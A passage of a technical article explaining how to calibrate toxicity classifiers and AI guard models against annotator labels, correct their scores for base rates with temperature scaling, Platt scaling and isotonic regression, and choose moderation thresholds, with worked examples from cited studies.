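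Vidgen and colleagues drew the harm-frequency plot for Perspective in their study of election tweets. They started with 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to 2,620 candidates between 16 May and 8 June 2017, and took 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores. Five annotators labelled the tweets in random order, using Perspective's definition of toxicity and without seeing the scores. Each annotator had at least six weeks' experience of labelling hateful content and two further weeks of training.

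Even so, one annotator called only 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another called 103 toxic. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.37.

On Vidgen and colleagues' calibration curve, a score of 0.7 meant a probability of about 0.2 that an item was toxic. The curve was most precise at low scores, where annotators found almost nothing toxic, and less precise between about 0.5 and 0.8, where they disagreed more. Many platforms set their thresholds in or near that range, and Vidgen and colleagues suggest that extra labels might help most there.

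To test a correction, they fitted a curve to 80% of the tweets and applied it to the rest. The Brier score fell from 0.25, which is what giving every tweet a probability of 0.5 would score, to 0.06. Most of the improvement probably came from lowering the classifier's scores overall. If a tenth of the tweets were toxic, about the highest share that any annotator found, giving every tweet a probability of 0.1 would have scored 0.09. Both published figures also describe a sample spread evenly over the scale, not the 8.93 million tweets, most of which may have had low scores.

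A calibration plot shows how far a classifier's scores are from probabilities, which Perspective's AUC of 0.90 did not. It can also reveal a limit that correcting the scores cannot remove. Vidgen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues, using another 1,000 tweets and five other annotators. Its AUC was 0.745, and its curve never rose above a probability of 0.4. Even the tweets it scored highest were probably not hateful, so no threshold could have given a precision above about 40% on those 1,000 tweets.

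### What the separate annotator curves show

The curves that Vidgen and colleagues fitted to each annotator's labels also lie well below the diagonal, so Perspective's scores were too high whichever annotator one trusts. The scores were spread evenly over the scale and so averaged about 0.5, while individual annotators called between 1.2% and 10.3% of the tweets toxic. Even judged against the annotator who found the most toxicity, the scores were about five times too high on average.

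How much too high the scores were depends on the annotator, since the most and least sensitive annotators differed more than eightfold. More tweets would make each curve more precise but would not bring the curves together.

Annotators can differ in this way because they draw the line in different places or because they notice different things. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the first possibility in HateXplain, a collection of posts whose annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. It reports that when two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had highlighted substantially overlapping words in 73.1% of pairs. The annotators in those pairs seem to have seen the same evidence but set different standards for hate.

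All five annotators who judged Perspective were between 18 and 30, university educated and from European countries. Their curves can show how much people in one fairly narrow group disagree, but not where an older voter's or a candidate's curve would lie.

### One curve for several groups

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 comments a score of 0.3, and 300 of them are harmful, so the point lies on the diagonal. But half of the comments mention a religion, and only 10% of those are harmful, while 50% of the others are. The score is three times the actual rate for comments that mention a religion and much too low for the rest, so users who write about religion will have too many comments removed. This error is visible only if each half is plotted separately.

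Real toxicity classifiers make errors of this kind. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that ordinary training gave an overall calibration error (ECE) of 0.013, which looks almost perfect, but that the scores were significantly miscalibrated for every identity group tested, with errors from 0.029 to 0.134. A training method meant to protect the worst-served group removed the differences between groups by making the scores about equally bad for all of them, with an overall ECE of 0.118.

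Totals can also hide errors in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, found that the model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same share as the reference labels. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9% of the others as hateful, but the totals matched because the two kinds of error involved about the same number of tweets.

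The groups can also be groups of raters. DICES is a collection of 990 chatbot conversations rated for safety. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) divides the raters by the cultural values of their regions. 127 of the conversations (13%) are unsafe according to one group's ratings, and 223 (23%) are unsafe according to another's. An average classifier score of 0.18 would be too high for the first group and too low for the second, but about right for the two combined.

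Groups can differ in this way even when their averages are similar. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared men's and women's labels in a collection of texts rated for irony, which is not a harm but is similarly open to interpretation. Men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%, but the two groups' majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. No single score can match both groups on those texts. Training a model on the mixture of opinions slightly improved its fit to both groups, but the fit was still worse for women by the same margin. Part of that margin may be sampling noise, which is larger for a group with fewer or more varied labels.

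Separate plots need labels from every group in every bin, so the number of labels grows quickly. Five bins, two kinds of comment and two groups of raters make 20 points, and at 100 labels per point the platform needs 2,000 labels. A platform that can't collect that many could start with the bins near its threshold and the groups most likely to suffer from mistakes.

### Why majority labels penalise a correct prediction of disagreement

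Baan and colleagues point out a deeper problem with the usual plot. Suppose a classifier's score for each comment is exactly the share of readers who would call it toxic. No score could better predict what a random reader will say, but if the platform tests the classifier against majority labels, the points fall off the diagonal.

| Score and true share of readers | Labelled toxic by one random reader | By a majority of 5 | By a majority of 101 |
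|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 100% |

With equal numbers of comments at each score, the ECE is 0 against one random reader, 0.09 against a panel of five and 0.16 against a panel of 101. Adding annotators to the panel therefore makes this perfect classifier look worse. Against a panel, the points form an S, below the diagonal at low scores and above it at high ones. An analyst would normally conclude from this shape that the scores are too close to 0.5 and move them towards 0 and 1.

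Baan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They built an oracle that predicts the exact split of the 100 votes. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence is about 0.75. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, a one-number correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03.

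That correction hardly brought RoBERTa closer to people's opinions, reducing the average distance from 0.26 to 0.22. For two labels, the distance that Baan and colleagues use is the gap between the score and the share of raters on each item, and for three labels it is half the sum of the gaps. The correction led to fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the effect would be smaller on a typical stream, where most comments are plainly harmless.

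Correcting scores against majority labels can even worsen their calibration against individual annotators' labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) constructed data with three clusters of points. Annotators agreed about two of the clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third, so its majority label was always the same. Temperature scaling on the majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. It raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the corrected scores were close to certainty for a label that only 70% of annotators chose.

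ECE can still be used where people disagree, provided the labels record the event that the score is meant to predict. Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using it in such cases, which goes further than their evidence requires. Their oracle fails because its scores predict a random annotator's label but are compared with the majority label. If a platform will decide each case by a majority of five reviewers, that majority is the right label to plot, and a score of 0.7 that leads to removal 84% of the time is too low. If the score is supposed to describe a random reader, the platform can keep ECE and change the labels, as Tao and colleagues do. They draw one annotator's label at random for each item, calculate ECE, repeat this 100 times and take the average.

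### Plotting against the share of raters

To draw a plot for a random reader, the platform replaces the harmful share in each bin with the average share of raters who called the comments harmful. One label per comment from a randomly chosen rater is enough, because it gives the right share on average. Spreading the same number of labels over more comments usually makes the plotted point more precise. Suppose 20% of readers object to half of the comments in a bin and 60% object to the other half. The average of 40% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with one label on each of 500 comments, and 2.8 points with five labels on each of 100 comments.

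Two of the 2026 studies found that one label per item is also enough to fit a correction. On ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues reached an ECE of 2.8% for RoBERTa with one random label per item and 3.2% with the full distribution of votes, compared with 10.6% with majority labels. On Instagram comments, Bisharat and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.146 with either one label per comment or five. The label has to come from a random member of the panel, not from a vote or a senior reviewer.

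Several ratings per comment are necessary for a different purpose. If half of the raters' labels in the 0.5 bin are "toxic", every comment there may divide readers evenly, or half of the comments may offend everybody and the other half nobody. Both give a point on the diagonal. The Brier score against rater shares tells them apart:

Brier score against shares = average of (score − share of raters)²

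It is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. (Some papers, including Dogah's, add up the squared gaps for every label, which doubles the figure when there are two.)

With few raters, even a perfect classifier cannot reach 0 on this measure. If a share q of all readers object to a comment and n of them rate it, the observed share differs from q by chance, and the expected squared gap is

q × (1 − q) / n

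For an evenly divided comment, this floor is 0.05 with five raters and 0.0025 with 100. Researchers who compare classifiers on five ratings per comment should therefore report it, as Bisharat and colleagues do.

A calibration plot that compares scores with the share of raters who object also depends on who is on the panel. If 20% of one group of readers and 60% of another object to a typical comment scored 0.4, a panel with equal numbers from each group gives 40%, and the score looks perfectly calibrated. On a site where nine in ten readers belong to the first group and the rest to the second, the right figure is 24%. The platform can correct for this by weighting raters' labels, just as it weights score bands, but only if it knows the make-up of its readership and recorded each rater's group rather than only the totals.

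The cut-off that turns annotators' shares back into yes-or-no labels can also spoil the comparison. *Bielik Guard* (2026) trained a safety classifier for Polish on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category. For evaluation, it counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators had put it there, but counted a classifier score of 0.5 or more as a yes. If 55% of annotators chose a category and the classifier correctly gave it 0.55, that score would count as a false alarm.

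### Whether classifiers can predict a split

Researchers now often directly test how well models predict disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared competition, had one task for predicting the distribution of labels for each item and another for predicting each annotator's label. Recent work has had mixed results.

Majority labels appear to make models overconfident. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen-3 model with 8 billion parameters to detect offensive tweets. When the model was trained on majority labels, many of its probabilities were near 0 or 1, and the average gap between its probability and the share of annotators who called a tweet offensive was 0.196. A method that also rewarded the model for matching the annotators' split reduced this gap to 0.160, and accuracy rose slightly,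 from 81.7% to 83.6%.

Bisharat and colleagues found a larger gain without retraining. They studied the severity of 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had called cyberbullying. All five annotators chose the same severity level for only 4.1% of the comments. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294 against the share of annotators who chose each level. Correcting its probabilities with majority labels lowered the score to 0.164, correcting them with the shares lowered it to 0.144, and retraining on the shares as well gave 0.137. Having only five annotators set a floor of 0.069. F1, averaged over the severity levels, stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, so a developer who watched only F1 would have seen almost no difference. Because the study left out comments that most annotators found harmless, it provides little evidence about the boundary between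 harmful and harmless comments.

Dogah compared the two kinds of correction in nine combinations of model and dataset, none of them about harm. In all nine, the correction fitted to majority labels matched the annotators' shares less well than the one fitted to the shares. The average difference in Brier score was 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agree, and 0.079 for sentence pairs. The comparison somewhat favours the correction fitted to the shares, because Dogah fitted it on half of the same collection that supplied the test items.

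More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model estimate how annotators will split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate the share of annotators who would say yes to questions about hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. On items where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, models trained to reason towards a single checkable answer came closer to the true share than comparable conventional models in only 18% of comparisons. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

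Matching the overall pattern of disagreement is also easier than finding the comments that cause it. Bisharat and colleagues measured confidence as the highest probability that a model gave to any label on comments it had not seen, and its correlation with disagreement was only about 0.12. When the model's uncertainty was used to detect contested comments, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, and calibration did not improve it. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) reports higher correlations, from 0.37 to 0.45, between a model's confidence and annotators' agreement on three collections of toxic or hateful posts. But it defines confidence as the probability that the model gave to the majority label during training, and a moderator looking at a new comment doesn't know the majority label. A platform that wants to know which comments divide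 its readers still has to ask several readers about each one.

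## Correcting scores for overconfidence and for the base rate

A platform whose calibration plot misses the diagonal can use the same labels to recalibrate its scores, which means fitting a function that turns each score into a better probability. The right function depends on what is wrong with the scores. An overconfident classifier gives scores too close to 0 and 1, so they need to move towards the middle. A classifier calibrated for a stream with more harm gives scores that are too high everywhere, so they all need to come down.

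Most corrections are easiest to write in terms of the logit, the number that the sigmoid function turns into a score. Anyone who has only the score can recover it:

logit = ln(score / (1 − score))

(This fails if the provider has rounded the score to exactly 0 or 1.) The corrected score is the sigmoid of

a × logit + b

A value of a between 0 and 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a negative b lowers all of them.

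| Method | a | b | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fitted | 0 | Labelled items |
| Platt scaling | Fitted | Fitted | Labelled items |
| Contextual calibration | 1 | Set from the score of a blank text | No labels |
| Base-rate correction | 1 | Set from the old and new base rates | Both base rates |

Isotonic regression, another common method, uses labelled items but no formula.

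### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, so a is 1/T. The analyst tries different temperatures on labelled items and keeps the one with the lowest log loss:

log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct label)

Log loss is high for confident mistakes. A harmless prompt adds 4.6 to the total loss if its score is 0.99 and 1.2 if its score is 0.7. Suppose a guard model gives 100 prompts a score of 0.99 and only 80 of them are harmful. The temperature that minimizes log loss on these prompts is 3.3. Dividing by it reduces each prompt's logit from 4.6 to 1.4 and its score to 0.80.

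Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs few labels, and a hundred can be enough to help. But it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and it changes scores of 0.1 and 0.9 by equal amounts in opposite directions. It therefore cannot correct the invented classifier, whose scores are too high throughout. For example, only 12% of the comments that the classifier scores at 0.5 are harmful.

The best temperature for the invented stream is about 0.5, which makes the scores more extreme. Four-fifths of the comments score 0.1, but only 0.5% of those are harmful, so lowering their scores reduces the log loss most. The same temperature raises scores of 0.7 to 0.84, although only 30% of the comments with that score are harmful. The expected calibration error (ECE) still falls from 0.135 to 0.056. A platform that looked only at ECE would think its scores had improved, although they had become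 worse where it was most likely to set a threshold.

The temperature also depends on the mix of labelled items. If the platform labelled 100 comments from each band and fitted the temperature without sampling weights, it would get a value of about 1.1, which would pull the scores slightly towards 0.5.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits both a and b, so it can stretch or squeeze the scores and shift them. On the invented stream, the best values are about 1.49 for a and −2.00 for b. This table compares the corrections, assuming that every comment has the middle score of its band and that the platform has enough labels to ignore sampling error.

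| Score | Share harmful | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 16% | 3.7% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 84% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 99% | 78% | 80% |

Platt scaling works well here because the true curve happens to be close to the shape it assumes. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) points out that logistic regression, which has the same form, is miscalibrated whenever the real probabilities follow some other curve. The AI company Abzu warns that the original version of Platt scaling, which uses the raw score instead of the logit, can make good scores worse. This is because no choice of a and b leaves every score unchanged. The version with logits avoids this problem, since a = 1 and b = 0 change nothing.

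Isotonic regression drops the assumption about shape. MathWorks describes it as fitting a free-form line whose only restriction is that it never decreases. The procedure is simple:

1. Sort the labelled items by score, and write 1 for each harmful item and 0 for each harmless one.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
3. Continue, averaging over larger groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

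If six comments in ascending order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth labels are out of order, so isotonic regression averages them and gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The two highest-scoring comments now have a probability of 1, based on two labels. If we label 100 comments from the invented stream's bottom band, there is a 61% chance that none are harmful, and isotonic regression would then give all 80,000 comments in the band a probability of 0.

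Platt scaling is less vulnerable to this because every label affects the whole curve. With 100 labels in each of the five bands, its estimate at a score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the harmful share calculated from that band's labels alone. In the bottom band, the standard errors are about 0.2 and 0.7 points respectively. This precision is only useful if the curve's assumed shape is roughly right. A sensible approach is to fit Platt scaling when labels are scarce, plot the harmful share in each band against the fitted curve, and switch to isotonic regression if the two clearly differ and at least several hundred labels are available.

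Both methods also fit the scores to the base rate of the labelled items. If a platform labels comments from its own stream and uses the sampling weights, the corrected scores are already probabilities for that stream, and correcting for the base rate again would make them too low.

### Why the ranking stays the same

A correction is strictly increasing if it always turns a higher score into a higher probability. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if a is positive. Such corrections keep the comments in the same order, so they cannot change the AUC.

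The same combinations of precision and recall also remain available, provided the threshold moves with the scores. The Platt correction above turns 0.6 into 0.20, so the invented platform would flag the same 5,000 comments if it lowered its threshold to 0.20. If it kept the threshold at 0.6, it would flag only the 2,000 comments in the top band.

Temperature scaling leaves a model's decisions unchanged only if the threshold is 0.5, though papers on the method often omit this condition. With a temperature of 6, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.59, so a threshold of 0.9 must be lowered to 0.59 to keep the same decisions.

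Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, so it can give the same probability to comments with different scores. The platform then cannot set a threshold between those comments unless it also keeps the original scores.

Recalibration therefore cannot correct a classifier's error on an individual comment. Kumar and colleagues found that Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic. A correction might lower that score to 0.3, but real insults that scored 0.83 would also drop to 0.3, and the compliment would still rank above every comment that originally scored lower.

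### Moving a probability to a stream with a different base rate

Developers often calibrate a classifier on a set with a much higher proportion of harmful items than the stream it will be used on. If they know both base rates, they can correct the scores for the difference without new labels.

The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with a given score is harmful are

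odds of harm = (share of harmful items with this score / share of harmless items with this score) × base-rate odds

Suppose harmful items have the same distribution of scores in both streams, and so do harmless items. The fraction in brackets is then the same in both streams and cancels out, which leaves

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.8 is calibrated on a set in which half the comments are toxic, so the old odds are 4 and the old base-rate odds are 1. If 2% of the comments in the new stream are toxic, the new base-rate odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. The new odds are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, which is a probability of about 7.5%.

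The same result follows from counting comments. Odds of 4 on the half-toxic set mean that toxic comments are four times as likely as harmless ones to score about 0.8. If 4% of toxic comments and 1% of harmless ones score about 0.8, then 100,000 comments in the new stream will include 80 such comments from the 2,000 toxic ones and 980 from the 98,000 harmless ones. Of these 1,060 comments, 7.5% are toxic.

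| Score calibrated on a half-toxic set | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 28% | 8.7% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 67% | 33% |

A score of 0.5 on such a scale only means that the comment is as likely to be toxic as one picked at random. When harm is rare, the corrected probability is also sensitive to the estimate of the base rate. If the true base rate were 1% instead of 2%, a comment with a score of 0.8 would have a 3.9% chance of being toxic, about half the chance at 2%.

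The base-rate correction shifts every logit by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old base-rate odds. For a move from 50% to 2%, the shift is ln(0.0204), or −3.9. Temperature scaling can't reproduce this shift because it only divides the logits by a constant. Since every logit moves by the same amount, the ranking of the scores doesn't change.

The assumption about score distributions holds if the new stream contains the same kinds of harmful and harmless content in different proportions. It can easily fail if developers chose their test items for difficulty. XSTest, for example, is a set of prompts for chatbots in which the 250 safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones. Ordinary harmless prompts would get high scores less often than these. If 0.2% of harmless comments in the new stream scored about 0.8, instead of 1%, then 196 harmless comments and 80 toxic ones would have that score,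 and the right probability would be 29%. A test set with unusually blatant abuse could cause other errors.

A platform can check the assumption by labelling a few hundred items near the score that matters. If the corrected probability is 7.5%, about 15 of 200 random comments with that score should be toxic. If 58 are toxic, the correction is badly wrong, and the platform should fit a new one to labels from its own stream.

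### Two statements about Perspective

Researchers appear to disagree about whether Perspective's scores are probabilities. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of how often language models produce toxic text, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) write that the score can be read as a probability of toxicity because the model is calibrated with isotonic regression. Hartmann and colleagues call the score uncalibrated. Both papers cite Jigsaw's documentation on score normalisation.

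The base rate largely explains how Jigsaw could truthfully say that it had calibrated the scores while a researcher with a stream of ordinary comments would still find them far too high. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw used a half-toxic set, and isotonic regression on such a set produces probabilities that are correct for a stream in which half the comments are toxic. Normalising each new model on the same half-toxic set also helps a provider keep a customer's old threshold usable.

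The distinction affects how to read the results of Gehman and colleagues, who counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-3 wrote at least one such text for 50% of non-toxic prompts, and GPT-2 for 48%. If 2% of the models' texts were toxic and the score distributions were the same as in Jigsaw's set, a text scored exactly 0.5 would have only a 2% chance of being toxic. Comparisons between models are less affected, because the cut-off was the same for all.

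Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. But this agreement cannot show whether a score of 0.5 means a 50% probability that a text is harmful.

The base rate does not seem to explain everything, however. A change in the base rate alone would multiply the odds by the same number at every score. Kumar and colleagues, who counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", report how often Perspective was right in each band of scores. Assuming a cut-off of 0.5, their figures imply these multipliers:

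| Perspective score | Comments rated toxic | Odds multiplied by | Base rate that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 10% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.9–1 | At most 50% | At most 0.05 | At most 5% |

The same comments cannot have three different base rates, so Perspective's high scores were too high even after allowing for the half-toxic set, at least as predictions of these ratings. The comments came from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, while Perspective was trained mainly on Wikipedia and news sites, and "moderately toxic" may be a stricter standard than Jigsaw's. Someone who still has Perspective scores for a collection of comments should therefore treat the base-rate correction as a first approximation and fit Platt scaling to labels from that collection.

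### How well the corrections work on guard models

Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of these corrections on guard models, measuring the ECE of nine guards on twelve datasets. Their ECE compares a guard's confidence with how often its verdict is correct. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' answers, 11.4%. But ECE varied widely between datasets, and WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On prompts written to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

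Liu and colleagues first fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest and used it everywhere else. This barely changed the average ECE on prompts, except for the original Llama Guard, where it fell from 28.5% to 26.3%. On answers it helped eight of the nine guards, by up to 3.3 percentage points, but raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature fitted to 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test items worked better:

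| Guard, on WildGuard's test prompts | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

The remaining errors are still large, partly because temperature scaling treats "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts alike. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the 754 harmful prompts in this set and flagged 4.4% of the 971 harmless ones, so about 22% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong but only 8% of its "unsafe" ones. Its "safe" verdicts therefore need a much larger correction, and a method that can shift the scores as well as scale them should do better.

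A different base rate can reverse the direction in which scores need to shift. If Llama Guard 3 had the same error rates on a stream with 2% harmful prompts, about 77% of its "unsafe" verdicts would be wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of its "safe" verdicts. A correction that suited the test set would make the scores worse on that stream.

Contextual calibration promises to find the shift without labels. The analyst gives the guard a text with no content and treats any preference for one verdict as a bias to remove:

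corrected odds of harm = odds of harm × (probability of "safe" for the blank text / probability of "unsafe" for the blank text)

Liu and colleagues used a single space as the blank text. Llama Guard 3 gave it a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 9.5 and turns a score of 0.10 into 0.51. WildGuard gave it 99.5%, so the correction multiplies the odds by 199 and turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67.

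They found that contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards that can judge prompts, and they recommend it for that purpose. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, and for most of these guards the correction raises the scores, which is bound to look good on such sets. The results are different on the two sets with the largest shares of safe prompts:

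| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | ECE on OpenAI's moderation set (31% harmful) | ECE on ToxicChat (13% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 33.8% → 58.7% | 19.8% → 39.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 13.7% → 39.4% | 15.9% → 22.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 13.9% → 28.3% | 14.5% → 21.7% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 30.2% → 15.6% | 20.5% → 9.5% |

The correction helped Aegis-Guard-Defensive, an Nvidia guard that leaned towards "unsafe", because it lowered that guard's scores. It made the other three guards worse. A blank prompt is harmless, so a guard is right to give it a high probability of being safe. Correcting that probability to 50% assumes that harmful and harmless items are equally common. On chatbots' answers, contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards.

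Batch calibration, a related method, uses the guard's average score on a batch of unlabelled items instead of its score on a blank text. It has the same weakness when harm is rare. The invented classifier's average score is 0.174, so the method would multiply the odds by 0.826 / 0.174, or 4.7. This would raise a score of 0.5 to 0.83, although only 12% of the comments originally scored 0.5 are harmful.

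Some guards also respond to the wrong part of the conversation, which recalibration cannot fix. Liu and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify a blank answer, which is equally harmless after any prompt. The model gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

### Temperatures fitted on balanced items

Hu reports much larger gains from temperature scaling on Safety-Flag, a test of roughly 1,400 items, half of them harmful, drawn from seven benchmarks. Six general-purpose language models chose whether to flag each item. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

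| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |

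Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It worked better than in the study by Liu and colleagues, probably because there were about 700 labelled items and they came from the same mixture as the test items. It did not change any decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B still missed more than half of the harmful ones even though its ECE before correction was about the lowest.

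Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31% and 6%. These figures mostly reflect which mistakes each model makes and are not evidence of poor calibration within each class. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have large gaps between confidence and accuracy within each class. If it gives ten comments a score of 0.7 and seven are harmful, it is right about all seven harmful comments and wrong about all three harmless ones, with a confidence of 0.7 each time.

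Asking the six models to state their confidence from 1 to 10 required no labels and gave each a lower ECE than its uncorrected token probabilities did. With stated confidence, the ECE was 4.0% for OLMo and 18.9% for Llama. But stated confidence was worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes, and a ten-point scale allows few possible thresholds.

Hu concludes that a platform can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature to held-out items, but this is correct only if the items have the same base rate as the platform's stream. If half the items are harmful, the fitted temperature gives probabilities for a stream that is half harmful, and the platform still has to correct for its own base rate. For example, if Gemma-2-9B gives a comment a score of 0.999, dividing the logit by a temperature of 6.2 lowers the score to 0.75. If 2% of the stream is harmful, the base-rate correction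 then lowers it to about 0.06.

That 6% could be too low, because several of the seven benchmarks contain harmless items chosen to look suspicious, and ordinary harmless comments should rarely score 0.999. Even so, the size of the correction is a reason not to use the 0.75. The correction also applies only to the prompt used for fitting. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of harmless items Gemma flagged in one benchmark fell from 26% to 4%, and the share of harmful items it missed rose from 6% to 46%.

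Hu did not fit temperatures for the four dedicated guards in the study. Their uncorrected ECE was between 7.6% and 17.8%, compared with an average of 20.5% for the general-purpose models on the same benchmarks. The training data for two of the guards overlapped with the test data.

A different training method can reduce overconfidence before any correction. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard, which measures how well each label explains the text, had an average ECE of 8.75%. The average was 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, which predicts a verdict in the usual way. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and note that the real ratio of unsafe to safe content is often unknown.

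The base-rate correction is especially simple for LLaDA-Guard, because its logit is an estimate of the log of how many times as likely the text is under "unsafe" as under "safe". A platform where 2% of prompts are unsafe would subtract 3.9 from the logit before applying the sigmoid. A prompt would then have a 50% probability of being unsafe only if its text were 49 times as likely under "unsafe", which corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.98.

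## Choosing the threshold

A calibrated score gives the probability that a comment is harmful, but a platform still has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts. The choice depends mainly on how bad each kind of mistake is and on what happens to a flagged comment. Several rules for choosing a threshold are in use, and they do not all give the same one on the invented stream.

| Rule | What it requires | When it fits | Threshold in the example |
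|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected cost, with a miss four times as costly as a false alarm | Calibrated probabilities and the relative cost of the two errors | The classifier acts alone | 0.6 |
| Precision of at least 80% | Labels on flagged comments | A flag leads to a penalty | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate of at most 1% | Labels on harmless comments | Harmless users should rarely notice the classifier | 0.8 |
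| Capacity of 5,000 reviews | Only the scores | Moderators check every flag | 0.6 |
| Best F1 | Labels that reflect the stream's base rate | Nobody can say what the errors cost | 0.6 |
| As many flags as harmful comments | A good estimate of the base rate | Researchers compare amounts of harm | Between 0.6 and 0.8 |

The thresholds in every row except the last come from the borders between score bands. Every rule except review capacity needs labelled items with scores in the middle of the scale, because a sample of only very high and very low scores gives the same results at every threshold in between.

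### Least expected cost

Let p be the probability that a comment is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the comment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Leaving it up costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

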